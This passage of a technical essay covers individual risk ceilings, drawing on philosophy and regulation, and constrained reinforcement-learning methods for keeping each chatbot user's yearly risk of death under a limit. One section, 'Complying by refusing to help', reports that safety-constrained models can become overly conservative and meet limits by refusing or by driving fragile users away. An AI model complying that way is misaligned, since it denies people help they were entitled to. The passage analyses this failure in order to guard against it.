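$$\frac{10{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}\times\frac{2}{10{,}000} = \frac{2}{1{,}000{,}000} .$$

Before the draw, each person's risk is 1 in 500,000, which is one-fiftieth of a ceiling of 1 in 10,000. After the draw, 10,000 people each face a risk of 1 in 5,000, twice the ceiling, so whether the policy breaks the limit depends on when the risk is measured. By Diamond's argument, the draw is fairer than exposing a fixed group of 10,000, but the people it picks still bear the risk, and their good odds beforehand do not make them any safer.

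Repeating the draw strengthens the case for it, because repetition evens out the risks that people actually bear as well as their prospects. If the same 10,000 people bore the risk for 50 years, each would have about a 1 in 100 chance of dying from it. With a new draw every year, about 60% of people would never be picked, and only 1.4% would be picked three or more times. Someone picked three times would have a total risk of death of 6 in 10,000.

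#### Unknown risks are not random risks

The argument for a draw doesn't apply if the people at risk are already fixed but nobody knows who they are. Imagine that 10,000 people in the same population carry a gene that makes an activity dangerous for them. Each carrier faces a risk of 2 in 10,000, and the same people face it every year, but an official without a genetic test would estimate everyone's risk at 2 in a million.

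Steuwer uses a similar case to revise contractualism. A dust cloud over California will kill exactly one person, who is genetically vulnerable to it. He argues that this person can object to certain death, even though nobody can identify them. With the roulette wheel, no one is certain to die until it has spun, so each person's objection is very weak. If the alternative were for an identified man to lose his leg, Steuwer would permit the wheel but not the dust cloud.

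Frick's theory uses the probabilities available to the person choosing, and Rüger objects to this with a hypothetical case. A villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and demands a decision about which to shoot at. He can shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose thicker glass will deflect the bullets but shatter and disfigure the hostages. Rüger rates a life in full health at 10, a disfigured life at 9.5 and death at 0.

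If everyone can see that a woman named Zeta is in the weak box, a contractualist saves her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box. Shooting at that box then gives each hostage an expected value of 9.62, compared with 9.52 for shooting at the others, so under Frick's theory we should let the person inside die. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should change the answer.

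The objection applies to per-person limits too. If a limit covered only the risks an operator knew about, the operator could comply by not finding out who is susceptible.

According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, a theory that looks only at people's prospects also cannot explain why those harmed by useful but risky practices should be compensated. The philosopher Jussi Suikkanen proposes a middle view that counts both the harms that occur and the risks people live with.

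### The size of the population

A limit on individual risk does not account for how many people bear that risk. Adler makes this criticism in *Against "Individual Risk"* (2005), using three hazards that each expose people to a 1 in a million risk of death.

| Hazard | People exposed | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| An isolated waste dump | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| A toxin in the workplace | 1 million | 1 |
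| A chemical in drinking water | 100 million | 100 |

A ceiling on individual risk treats all three the same. It can also rank hazards in the wrong order. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year forbids exposing 100 people to a risk of 2 in 10,000, which would cause one death every 50 years on average. The same limit allows exposing 10 million people to a risk of 0.9 in 10,000, which would cause an average of 900 deaths a year.

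Regulators can fix half of this problem by adding a total budget. A budget of 2 expected deaths a year would rule out the activity that kills 900 people, whatever the risk to each of them. The EPA combined measures of individual and total risk in its benzene rule for this reason, and Frick's concession about the miners also supports combining them.

Even with a total budget, the limit still forbids the smaller activity. Supporters of the limit can accept this in order to protect the 100 people, or they can make the limit less absolute. Finkel and Johnson propose giving intolerable risks paramount but not infinite weight. One simple version would count any risk above the limit 100 times. The excess risk to the 100 people adds up to 0.01 expected deaths, which would then weigh as much as one death. A regulator would stop the activity unless stopping it would cause about one death or more elsewhere.

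Adler also objects that these limits usually cover the added risk from a single source. The person most exposed to a waste dump may be rich, healthy and likely to live to 90, while someone with a smaller exposure is poor and ill. A limit on one source is therefore a bad way to reduce inequality between people's lives. Adler would instead estimate how each policy changes the distribution of lifespan and of lifetime income and health.

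His criticism is convincing if the aim is equality. But a ceiling on each person's risk can also limit what a company may do to someone else. The owner of a dump cannot excuse putting a neighbour at high risk by pointing out that the neighbour is otherwise lucky.

### Consent and benefit

In *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, his second paper of 1980, Keeney observes that large projects such as power plants often put a small group at risk while a different group receives the benefits. The case for a ceiling on each person's risk is strongest for such projects, because nobody can tell the people at risk that the project was in their own interest.

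With the second vaccine, by contrast, the children who bear the risk are the ones who benefit. The government can tell each of them, including those who later die, that it chose what was best for them given what it knew. A ceiling on individual risk that would forbid this vaccine needs some other justification, such as doubt about whether the benefit is real.

Consent can make an unequal risk easier to defend. The philosopher Iris Marion Young, whom Adler quotes, thought an inequality is probably not unjust if it results from the "uncoerced and considered decisions" of the people who end up worse off. But a worker whose only alternative is unemployment may not be free to refuse, and people cannot consider a risk nobody has told them about.

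A random draw raises the question of which risk people have consented to. Someone might accept a 1% chance of being picked for a dangerous task that carries a 2 in 10,000 risk, which makes their overall risk 2 in a million, and then want to withdraw after being picked. If the organisers allow this, only people who accept the 2 in 10,000 risk will bear it. If they don't, they are holding people to an agreement made when the risk was 2 in a million.

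## A separate constraint for every person

A developer who wants both kinds of limit can put them in one training problem. Let $J(\pi)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ is expected to earn in a year, $R_i(\pi)$ the yearly risk of death it imposes on person $i$, $L$ the per-person limit and $D$ the total budget. The problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_i(\pi) \le L \ \text{ for every person } i, \qquad \sum_i R_i(\pi) \le D .$$

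For a service with a million users, this makes a million and one constraints. Most of them have no effect, because most people's risk would stay below the limit anyway.

### A price for each person's risk

As with an average budget, training can put a price on each constraint. With a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ for person $i$'s limit and $\mu \ge 0$ for the total budget, the quantity to maximise is

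$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda,\mu) = J(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(R_i(\pi)-L\big) - \mu\Big(\sum_i R_i(\pi) - D\Big).$$

Collecting the terms that contain $R_i$ gives

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda,\mu) = J(\pi) - \sum_i (\mu+\lambda_i)\,R_i(\pi) + \mu D + L\sum_i \lambda_i .$$

The last two terms do not depend on the policy, so training applies a penalty of $\mu+\lambda_i$ to each unit of person $i$'s risk. The penalty $\mu$ is the same for everyone, and $\lambda_i$ is an additional penalty that protects person $i$.

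Training alternates between two steps. It improves the policy at the current prices, then estimates everyone's risk, $\hat R_i$, and adjusts the prices:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_i + \eta(\hat R_i - L)\big), \qquad \mu \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\ \mu + \eta'\Big(\sum_i \hat R_i - D\Big)\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ and $\eta'$ are step sizes. Each person's surcharge rises while their estimated risk is above the limit and falls while it is below. It cannot fall below zero, because a negative surcharge would reward the policy for endangering someone. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this as the standard update for language models with several constraints.

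In the invented medicines service, the best policy within both limits gives detailed advice in half of group B's conversations and about 10% of group A's. Giving advice only part of the time is optimal only when the reward for advice equals the penalty, so we can work out the penalties from the rewards. Advice to group A earns 100,000 per expected death and nobody in that group is near the per-person limit, so $\mu = 100{,}000$. Advice to group B earns 200,000 per expected death, so the extra penalty for each member must be $\lambda_i = 200{,}000 - 100{,}000 = 100{,}000$.

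These prices also prove that the policy is the best possible. When each penalty cancels its reward, only the last two terms of the formula remain, and they add up to 200,000 + 100,000 = 300,000. This policy earns that amount, which is the most that any policy within both limits can earn.

A multiplier also measures the gain from relaxing a limit. Suppose the developer raised the limit for one member of group B from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. Full advice would earn 20 more from that person, but it would use risk that could have earned 10 in group A. The net gain of 10 equals the extra risk of 1 in 10,000 multiplied by the surcharge of 100,000.

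### Prices that do not settle

The right prices are not enough to produce the right policy. At 200,000 per expected death, giving group B full advice, no advice or any mixture of the two scores the same. If the surcharge is slightly too low, the policy gives all of group B full advice, and if it is slightly too high, the policy gives them none. Training can swing between the two, so only the average over many rounds is one half. A developer who released the model from a single round might put all 10,000 people at twice the limit.

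In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object to using multipliers for language models. They argue that the guarantees hold for an average over training, and that nobody can average a large model's parameters in this way.

A common way to dampen the swings is to penalise departures from a starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, work out the best policy for any given multipliers. With reward $r$, cost $c$ and price $p$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, it has the form

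$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - p\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the starting model holds the policy back. The share of detailed advice now changes gradually with the price. If the starting chatbot gave such advice half of the time, a price of exactly 200,000 would leave group B at one half.

Huang and colleagues also avoid the alternation. They first find the multipliers from a sample of scored answers, which is relatively easy because the problem is convex, and then train the language model once. The first step has one unknown per constraint, which is convenient for a handful of safety rules but much less convenient when each of a million people has a constraint.

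### Prices for people who are not in the data

A list of multipliers covers only the people in the training data, but a public service gains new users every day. A developer can instead use a function $\lambda(z)$ that computes a person's multiplier from their features $z$, such as the illnesses they mention and how often they use the service.

The theory comes from work on pointwise constraints, which must hold for almost every input rather than on average. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the multiplier for a case equals the influence of its constraint on the best solution, divided by the probability of such a case. The multiplier is therefore largest for people whose constraints strongly affect the solution and who rarely appear in the data.

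They illustrate the difficulty with a small problem, which can be read as a developer choosing one level of risk $\theta$ for everyone. The level should be as close to 1 as possible, but no higher than the level $x$ that each person can tolerate. Some people can tolerate almost no risk, so the right choice is 0. A developer who has only a sample of people will choose the lowest tolerance in the sample.

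If tolerances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest among a million people is typically below 1 in a million, and the error is negligible. But if very low tolerances are so rare that the chance of one below $x$ shrinks like $e^{-1/x}$, the lowest is typically about 0.07, and halving that error would take a sample of more than a trillion people.

Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro (2026), in *Learning Samples Importance*, train a neural network to produce the multiplier from a case's features, so that it also covers unseen cases. They prove that the resulting model is nearly optimal and that its average excess over the constraints is small. Both results require enough data, a network that can approximate the true multipliers, and the existence of a model that meets every constraint by some margin.

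Keeping the average excess over a limit small is a weaker guarantee than keeping everyone within the limit. *Everywhere Learning* similarly counts a model as successful if it meets the constraint with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, a service with a million users could leave 1,000 of them above the limit.

The learned multipliers had mixed results in tests. In three of four tasks, the network ranked a constraint that affected the solution above one that did not about 88% to 94% of the time on unseen cases. In the fourth, which trained a language model to forget certain examples, the figure was 71%. On a task of running a power grid, the average violation was 2.7%, compared with 0.5% for an earlier method that used a separate multiplier for each case.

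A learned penalty also cannot protect someone at high risk whose features look ordinary. If a seriously ill person doesn't tell the chatbot about the illness, the network applies the penalty it uses for healthy people.

#### Multipliers that spill over

In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) learn a separate multiplier for every state of a system, such as the position and speed of a car. They explain that applying one multiplier to the sum of the violations works badly because the penalty is the same in every state. The policy is then usually too cautious in safe states and still unsafe in hazardous ones.

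When a network sets the penalties, raising the penalty in one state also raises it in similar states. In a chatbot, a penalty meant for people with kidney disease could affect anyone who mentions kidneys. Later training can also erase a penalty that is still needed in a hazardous state. Both effects make the swings worse.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to compute a target multiplier for each state, $\max(0,\ \lambda(x)+\rho F(x))$, and train the network to match it. Here $\lambda(x)$ is the current multiplier, $F(x)$ is the predicted future violation and $\rho$ is a step size. They also add a penalty on the squared violation, which discourages violations before the multipliers have adjusted. Their method was more stable than the alternatives in their experiments. However, their convergence proof assumes a convex problem and a network that can represent the multipliers exactly, and neither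 assumption can be relied on for a large model.

### Counting only the excess

The rectified penalty needs no separate multiplier for each person. Write $[a]_+$ for $\max(a,0)$, which keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. Everyone is within the limit exactly when $\sum_i [R_i - L]_+ = 0$. Someone at three times the limit adds $2L$ to this sum, and someone at zero risk adds nothing, so one person's slack cannot pay for another's excess. The developer maximises

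$$J(\pi) - \mu\Big(\sum_i R_i(\pi) - D\Big) - \kappa \sum_i \big[R_i(\pi)-L\big]_+ ,$$

where the single number $\kappa$ is the extra price of risk above the limit.

In the invented service, let $\mu$ be 100,000 and $\kappa$ be 150,000. While a group B member's risk is below the limit, advice to that person brings a benefit of 200,000 per expected death and incurs a penalty of 100,000, so the policy gives more of it. Above the limit, the penalty rises to 250,000, so the policy gives less. The policy settles at the limit, without the swings that a single penalty rate for group B would cause.

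To hold the limit, the penalty $\kappa$ must be at least as large as the largest surcharge anyone needs, which here is 100,000. If $\kappa$ were 50,000, the charge for risk above the limit would be only 150,000, and the policy would give everyone in group B full advice, at twice the limit.

*Everywhere Learning* proves a general version of this. Capping every multiplier at some value is equivalent to letting any case exceed its limit, with a penalty of that value for each unit of excess. The paper recommends a cap because very large multipliers make learning unreliable and because the relaxation tends to affect only a few cases, the ones where meeting the limit reduces reward the most. In the invented service, these would be the seriously ill people whom the limit is meant to protect.

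In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) apply a learned relaxation of this sort to small language models, with a constraint on each training example. They argue that constraints on the average can create undesirable disparities between users. Their method reduced the worst violations and largely preserved performance on tasks including safe instruction following. A developer who used it for a per-person limit would need to check whose limits the training had relaxed.

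### Peng and colleagues' algorithm

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* applies the rectified penalty to individual answers. The aim is to bring the average of $[C]_+$ to zero, where $C$ is an answer's cost. Each round of training has five steps.

1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and two scoring models rate each answer's reward and cost.
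2. The algorithm sorts the answers into safe ones and unsafe ones.
3. For safe answers, the training objective is the reward alone. For unsafe answers, it is the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, all divided by $1+\lambda$.
4. The algorithm averages the two sets of objectives over the whole batch and adjusts the model to increase the result.
5. It raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the batch's average excess, up to a maximum, and updates two further networks that predict reward and cost while an answer is still incomplete.

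The division in the third step keeps unsafe answers on the same scale as safe ones. When $\lambda$ is 1, reward and cost each have a weight of 1/2. When $\lambda$ is 15, the maximum for Alpaca-7B, reward has a weight of 1/16 and cost has a weight of 15/16.

Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, this $\lambda$ never falls. The theory behind multipliers usually relies on Slater's condition, which requires some policy that meets the constraints with room to spare. No policy can do that here, because an average of $[C]_+$ is never below zero. Peng and colleagues therefore treat $\lambda$ as a penalty that grows until the violations stop. They prove that the penalised problem is equivalent to the strict one if $\lambda$ can grow without bound. If $\lambda$ is capped, a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty for an unsafe answer.

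#### From answers to people

A per-person version would change what the algorithm samples, sorts and penalises.

1. The developer samples people instead of prompts, with a representative set of each person's conversations.
2. A risk model estimates the chance of death in each conversation, and the algorithm scales the sum up to a full year to get $\hat R_i$.
3. The algorithm sorts people into those above $L$ and those at or below it.
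4. Risk costs $\mu$ in conversations with people below the limit and $\mu+\kappa$ in conversations with people above it.
5. After each round, $\kappa$ rises with the average excess per person, and $\mu$ moves up or down with the total.

The same conversation can satisfy one version of the constraint and violate the other. Suppose the per-answer ceiling is a 1 in a million chance of death, with one answer per conversation. The heavy user, who has 2,000 conversations a year with a 1 in 10 million risk each, reaches twice the per-person limit but never receives an answer above the ceiling. Someone who has a single conversation with a 1 in 20,000 risk receives an answer far above the ceiling but stays at half the yearly limit.

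A separate constraint for each person still lets safer conversations offset a riskier one, but only when they all belong to the same person. This seems acceptable because that person both gets the benefit and bears the risk. A developer who objects to any single answer being so dangerous can also limit the risk of each answer.

In the per-person version, the model also needs some input that shows how much risk a person faces over the year, so that it can treat a heavy user differently. Without that input, the extra penalty makes the model more cautious with everyone who asks questions similar to the heavy user's.

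### What other penalties leave open

Many recent methods with a similar aim still penalise an average. Pandit and colleagues use a fixed, rectified penalty, but they take the average first and rectify afterwards:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\big[\,\mathbb{E}[c]-d\,\big]_+ .$$

Suppose two answers have costs of 0.9 and 0.1 and the ceiling $d$ is 0.5. The average cost is 0.5, so this penalty is zero. Computing each answer's excess over $d$ before averaging, and counting answers below $d$ as zero, would give excesses of 0.4 and 0, for an average of 0.2.

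Pandit and colleagues deliberately constrain the average cost. They argue that a constraint on every answer would be brittle because training would focus on the worst violation it could find. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, their approach guarantees that a penalty of $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ keeps the average cost within $\varepsilon$ of the ceiling. Brittleness is a real concern for a constraint on every answer a model could give, but it is a weaker objection to limiting each person's yearly risk, which is already a sum over many conversations.

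Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, take a position between an average and a limit for every case. They constrain the conditional value at risk, which is roughly the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. For a loss $Z$, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_t\Big\{\,t + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\,[Z-t]_+\Big\}.$$

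Lee and colleagues apply this to the steps a system takes, but a developer could apply it to people's yearly risks. In the invented service, with $\alpha$ at 1%, it would require the average risk among the 10,000 people at highest risk to be no more than 1 in 10,000. Half of them could still face twice the limit if the other half faced no risk. It becomes a per-person limit only when $\alpha$ shrinks to one person in a million.

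| Method | What the constraint or penalty covers | What can offset an excess |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Average cost of all answers | Any safer answer |
| Pandit and colleagues | Excess of the average cost over a ceiling | Any safer answer |
| Lee and colleagues | Average over the worst share of cases | A less severe case within that share |
| Peng and colleagues | Excess of each answer | Nothing, though a large reward can outweigh it |
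| Hounie and colleagues | Excess of each training example | Nothing, though training can relax some limits |
| Per-person version | Excess of each person's yearly risk | Safer conversations with the same person |

Constraints on average cost are still in use. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, tests its method for language models on Dai and colleagues' constraint, which it calls the standard one.

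### When no policy can meet the limit

Some people's risk of death exceeds 1 in 10,000 whatever a chatbot does. If $R_i$ included all of a patient's risk and the illness alone put that risk at 50 in 10,000, the multiplier $\lambda_i$ would rise in every round. The policy would stop advising that patient, even if the advice helped, and a shared network could give similar people extreme multipliers too.

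The constraint therefore has to cover only the risk that the system adds:

$$R_i(\pi) - R_i(\pi_0) \le L ,$$

where $R_i$ now stands for all of the person's risk and $\pi_0$ is a baseline. The choice of baseline can decide whether the system complies. Suppose this patient's yearly risk is 50.9 in 10,000 with a new version of the chatbot.

| Baseline | Yearly risk under the baseline | Risk added by the new version | Within a limit of 1 in 10,000? |
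|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 50.0 in 10,000 | 0.9 in 10,000 | Yes |
| A chatbot that always refers the patient to a doctor | 49.0 in 10,000 | 1.9 in 10,000 | No |
| The previous version | 50.5 in 10,000 | 0.4 in 10,000 | Yes |

Comparing the service with its absence is closest to HSE's ceilings, which cover the risk from an activity. But the risk without the service is hard to estimate once most people use chatbots, because nobody knows what they would do without them. Comparing it with a referral is stricter, because the developer is then responsible for passing over a safer option. The previous version is the easiest baseline to test against, but it allows risk to build up. If each release may add a risk of 1 in 10,000 to that of the one before, ten releases could add 10 in 10,000.

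Huang and colleagues use a comparison of this last type, but with averages. Their constraints require a new language model's average safety score to exceed a reference model's by a set margin. One advantage is that anything that shifts all scores for a prompt by the same amount cancels out, as a patient's background risk would.

Added risk is a net figure, so it can hide deaths that the system causes. Suppose that among 10,000 similar patients, the advice saves three who would have died and kills two who would have lived. The added risk is −1 in 10,000, well within the limit. Li and colleagues would count those two as harmed relative to a reference action, which is either fixed in advance or taken from a baseline policy. But the data would show only one fewer death. A developer can estimate added risk from the death rates with and without the advice, without guessing which patients would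 have lived.

If the total budget also counts added risk, the developer should treat negative values as zero before summing, so that lives saved in one group cannot offset deaths in another.

### Complying by refusing to help

In the invented service, a referral to a doctor adds no risk, so a policy that refers everyone always meets the limit. This guarantees that the problem has a solution, but it also makes referring people an easy way to comply. If full advice carried a yearly risk of 1 in 100 for someone, the limit would allow it in only 1% of that person's conversations. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, note that models that put safety first may become overly conservative and refuse to respond.

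A person's total risk for the year also falls if they stop using the service, so a policy could meet the limit by being so unhelpful to fragile people that they leave.

A developer can guard against both by guaranteeing everyone a minimum benefit $m_i$, with a multiplier of its own. If full advice gives person $i$ a yearly benefit of $r_i$ at a yearly risk of $c_i$, the share of conversations with detailed advice, $x_i$, must satisfy

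$$\frac{m_i}{r_i} \le x_i \le \frac{L}{c_i} .$$

For group B, where full advice is worth 40, a policy can meet both requirements only if the minimum is 20 or lower. If the minimum is higher, someone has to choose which requirement to relax or send these people to a human professional.

A safer way of helping can reduce the conflict. Suppose the chatbot could also give group B advice with extra checks, which halves the risk to 1 in 10,000 but earns 28 a year instead of 40. With only a total budget, the optimiser would not use this option, because full advice for group B earns the most, 400,000. With the per-person limit, it would use the checked advice in all of group B's conversations and earn 380,000 in total, up from 300,000 without that option.

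Refusal may also be less safe than it looks. If some people do nothing after a referral, the cost of a referral should include the resulting deaths. A cost model that scores only the text of an answer will leave those deaths out.

### Noisy estimates

A developer can only estimate a person's probability of death, not observe it, and errors in the estimates affect the two kinds of penalty differently. Suppose a person's true risk is 80% of the limit, and each estimate is equally likely to be 50% too high or 50% too low. The estimates are then 120% or 40% of the limit. The multiplier rises a little after each high estimate and falls by more after each low one, so it stays close to zero. The rectified penalty is positive for high estimates and zero for low ones, so on average it penalizes an excess of 10% of the limit, even though the person's true risk is below the limit.

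Random noise therefore makes the rectified penalty too strict for people near the limit. The optimiser also tends to select options whose risks are underestimated, which makes the penalty less strict. If the model consistently underestimates a risk, the error does not average out under either method.

Chittepu and colleagues deal with uncertainty in two stages. During training, they add a margin to the estimated average cost, based on how much the costs vary. Afterwards, they test the finished model on data set aside for this purpose and release it only if an upper confidence bound on the cost is low enough. If it isn't, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". They count that outcome as safe, but mention that a developer might then go back to the base model, which could be more dangerous than the model that failed the test.

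A separate constraint for every person needs a much wider margin than a single constraint on an average. For one person, an estimate plus 1.64 standard errors gives 95% confidence, assuming normally distributed errors. To be 95% confident that a million people are all within the limit, a developer would need about 5.3 standard errors. If the standard error were a tenth of the limit, the highest acceptable estimate would fall from 84% of the limit to 47%. The people the developer knows least about would lose the most service, because their estimates have the largest standard errors.

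Per-answer limits also depend on where the cost model draws the line between safe and unsafe answers, and Pandit and colleagues show that training on comparisons can put that line in the wrong place. A comparison between two harmless answers still pushes up the cost of the less safe one, and five answers produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the reply suggests calling a locksmith. Dai and colleagues' cost model classed this reply as unsafe, while a classifier trained directly on safety labels classed it as safe.

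### Before and after a random draw

If a policy uses chance to decide who bears a risk, the constraint must state when the limit applies. Let $\xi$ be the result of the draw and $R_i(\pi,\xi)$ person $i$'s risk once the result is known. The two versions are

$$\text{before:}\quad \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[R_i(\pi,\xi)\big] \le L \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad\qquad \text{after:}\quad R_i(\pi,\xi) \le L \ \text{ for every } i \text{ and every } \xi .$$

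The second implies the first. The draw should include only the system's choices about how to treat people, not whether a harm then occurs. Otherwise, every risk would be either 0 or 1.

For example, the chatbot could give group B half advice by tossing a coin for each member at the start of the year and giving that person either full advice or none. Before the toss, everyone's risk is 1 in 10,000, which meets the limit. After the toss, about 5,000 people have a risk of 1 in 5,000.

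With multipliers, this policy scores the same as one that gives everybody advice in exactly half of their conversations, because both have the same expected rewards and risks. A rectified penalty gives them different scores if the developer rectifies before averaging over the coin toss. The average excess is then 1 in 20,000 per person for the yearly coin toss and zero for the exact-half policy.

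Tossing a coin in every conversation is not enough either. Each member of group B has 100 conversations, and about 46% of members would receive detailed advice in more than 50 of them, which puts them over the limit. To satisfy the stricter version, the chatbot has to count how many times it has given each person detailed advice.

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) does this within a single answer, without retraining the model. It adds the remaining safety budget to the state used to choose each word. Because costs are never negative, an exhausted budget cannot recover, so the method has to keep it from running out at any point. To limit yearly risk, the chatbot would have to carry the remaining budget from one conversation to the next.

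## Keeping account of each person's exposure over a year

An *exposure account* is a running record of the estimated risk to which the system has exposed one person in the current period. A chatbot can use it to check how much of that person's yearly limit is left.

The micromort, a one in a million chance of death, is a convenient unit for the account. HSE's ceiling for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, is an allowance of 100 micromorts a year. In the hypothetical medicines service, each conversation with detailed advice exposes a member of group B, the seriously ill users, to 2 micromorts, so 100 such conversations expose them to 200.

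### How the account works

Each time a person asks for advice, the system goes through five steps.

1. It estimates the risk of each possible response. For a member of group B, this is 2 micromorts for detailed advice, 1 for advice with extra checks and 0 for a referral to a doctor.
2. It looks up the person's remaining allowance.
3. It rules out any response whose risk exceeds that allowance.
4. The policy chooses among the other responses, with the remaining allowance and the time left in the year as part of its input.
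5. The system subtracts the risk of the chosen response from the allowance.

If $z_k$ is the allowance before the $k$-th conversation and $\hat p_k$ the estimated risk of the response, then

$$z_1 = L, \qquad z_{k+1} = z_k - \hat p_k .$$

The third step keeps $z_k$ from falling below zero, so the year's charges never add up to more than $L$. If the estimates are right, the person's chance of dying because of the system is at most $L$.

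The fourth step determines how well the system uses the allowance. Suppose 20 of a person's 100 conversations are urgent, and detailed advice is worth 5 in those and 1 in the rest. A policy that gives detailed advice until the allowance runs out will use it up on the first 50 conversations, about 10 of them urgent, for a total value of 90. It then refers the person to a doctor for the rest of the year. A policy that saves its allowance for urgent conversations can cover all 20 of them and 30 others, for a value of 130 at the same risk. In practice it would do slightly worse, because the number of urgent conversations can't be known in advance.

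### Training with a running budget

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) presents a general way to train such policies. The method adds the remaining budget to the state and replaces the reward with a large penalty once the budget falls below zero. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one, which standard training methods can solve without a multiplier.

In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target while avoiding an unsafe region, with a cost budget of 10. A method that limits the average cost kept the average at 9.95, but the costliest 1% of episodes had costs of about 13.2 or more. A second method, which includes the remaining budget in the state, lowered that 1% threshold to 9.1. Both methods did the main task about equally well. In a harder navigation task, a few episodes still exceeded the budget.

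In another of their tests, which involved balancing a double pendulum, methods that limited average cost learned to put the task first from some starting positions and safety first from others. If the starting positions were people, some would have borne much more of the cost than others.

The benefit of tracking the cost so far depends on how strict the limit is. In *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) showed this in a small invented environment. Under a limit on average cost, the best policy earned a reward of 15 whether or not it used past costs. When the limit applied to the average over the worst tenth of runs, the best policy earned 9.4 if it ignored past costs and 13.9 if it used them.

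A running tally does not protect anyone if the constraint still covers only the average. Moghimi and Ávila Pires separated the effect of the tally from that of the constraint in a simulated driving task with a budget of 25 per run.

| Running tally in the input | What the constraint limits | Average cost | Runs over budget | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Average cost | 19.2 | 29.2% | 36.7 |
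| Yes | Average cost | 21.1 | 32.6% | 36.8 |
| Yes | Only cost above the budget | 2.9 | 0.7% | 30.1 |

Adding the tally alone changed little. Limiting only the excess nearly eliminated overspending but reduced the reward by 18%. The researchers also trained a policy on many budgets at once, so that a developer could set the budget after training. This policy earned a reward of 33.3 and exceeded the budget in 9.4% of runs. An exposure account needs this flexibility because people start each conversation with different remaining allowances.

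*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tracks a budget within each response. It proves that an ideal policy stays within budget with probability one if a suitable policy exists. In practice, the system can try only a limited number of continuations. It kept 100% of responses within budget for a model with earlier safety training, but 91% for Alpaca-7B, which had no such training.

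All of these experiments started a new budget with each episode or response. They support the basic mechanism, but they do not show that a policy can manage one person's allowance over a year of separate conversations.

The method should at least scale to many users, because each conversation involves only one person's account. The policy therefore needs only one extra number, even if the service has a million users. Separate accounts for death, serious injury and other harms would be harder to handle. McMahan (2025) notes in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that with two or more constraints, finding even one non-random policy that meets them all is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case is unlikely to exist. His algorithm is fast for a fixed number of constraints, but it may exceed the budgets by a small margin.

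### Why the account must hold estimated risk

A death is a single event, unlike a robot's time in a danger zone, which builds up gradually. A count of actual deaths would therefore stay at zero for each user until that user died, which is too late to protect them.

Using actual deaths as the cost in Sauté RL would also make the budget useless, because only a policy with no chance of killing the person would comply with a budget below one death, while every policy would comply with a budget of one. The account therefore has to count the estimated chance of death in each conversation against the budget, whether or not anything goes wrong.

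This makes the account stricter than a limit on expected risk at the start of the year. McMahan explains that past costs alone cannot settle whether a policy meets a limit on expected cost, because the expectation also covers the other ways events could have gone. His method gives each possible next situation a budget of its own. If the current action has cost $c$ and leads to situation $s'$ with probability $P(s')$, the new budgets $b_{s'}$ must satisfy

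$$c + \sum_{s'} P(s')\,b_{s'} \le b ,$$

where $b$ is the current budget.

Suppose a healthy person has a 10% chance of falling seriously ill in January. The system could reserve 550 micromorts for the rest of the year if they fall ill and 50 if they don't. Their risk at the start of the year would meet the limit of 100 micromorts, since 0.1 × 550 + 0.9 × 50 = 100, but if they fell ill, they would then face 5.5 times the limit. Someone might accept this in advance, because advice is worth most during an illness. The simple account rules it out by allowing 100 micromorts in either case.

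The account is only as accurate as its risk estimates. If the true risks are twice the estimates, a person who has used the whole allowance of 100 micromorts has been exposed to 200. A developer who later discovers the error can correct each person's total only if the account also records what kinds of advice that person received.

### Accounts already in use

Radiation protection has the closest equivalent. Workers wear dosimeters, which measure the radiation they receive, and their employers record the total. ICRP recommends a limit of 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any year. At HSE's 1992 rate, 50 mSv adds a 1 in 400 chance of a fatal cancer, and the five-year maximum of 100 mSv adds a 1 in 200 chance. The limits apply to the dose, so employers can check them without waiting decades to see who develops cancer. British contractors who work at other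 companies' sites carry a radiation passbook, which shows the next site how much radiation they have already received.

These records hold doses and not risks, so their entries stay valid when scientists revise the estimated danger of each mSv.

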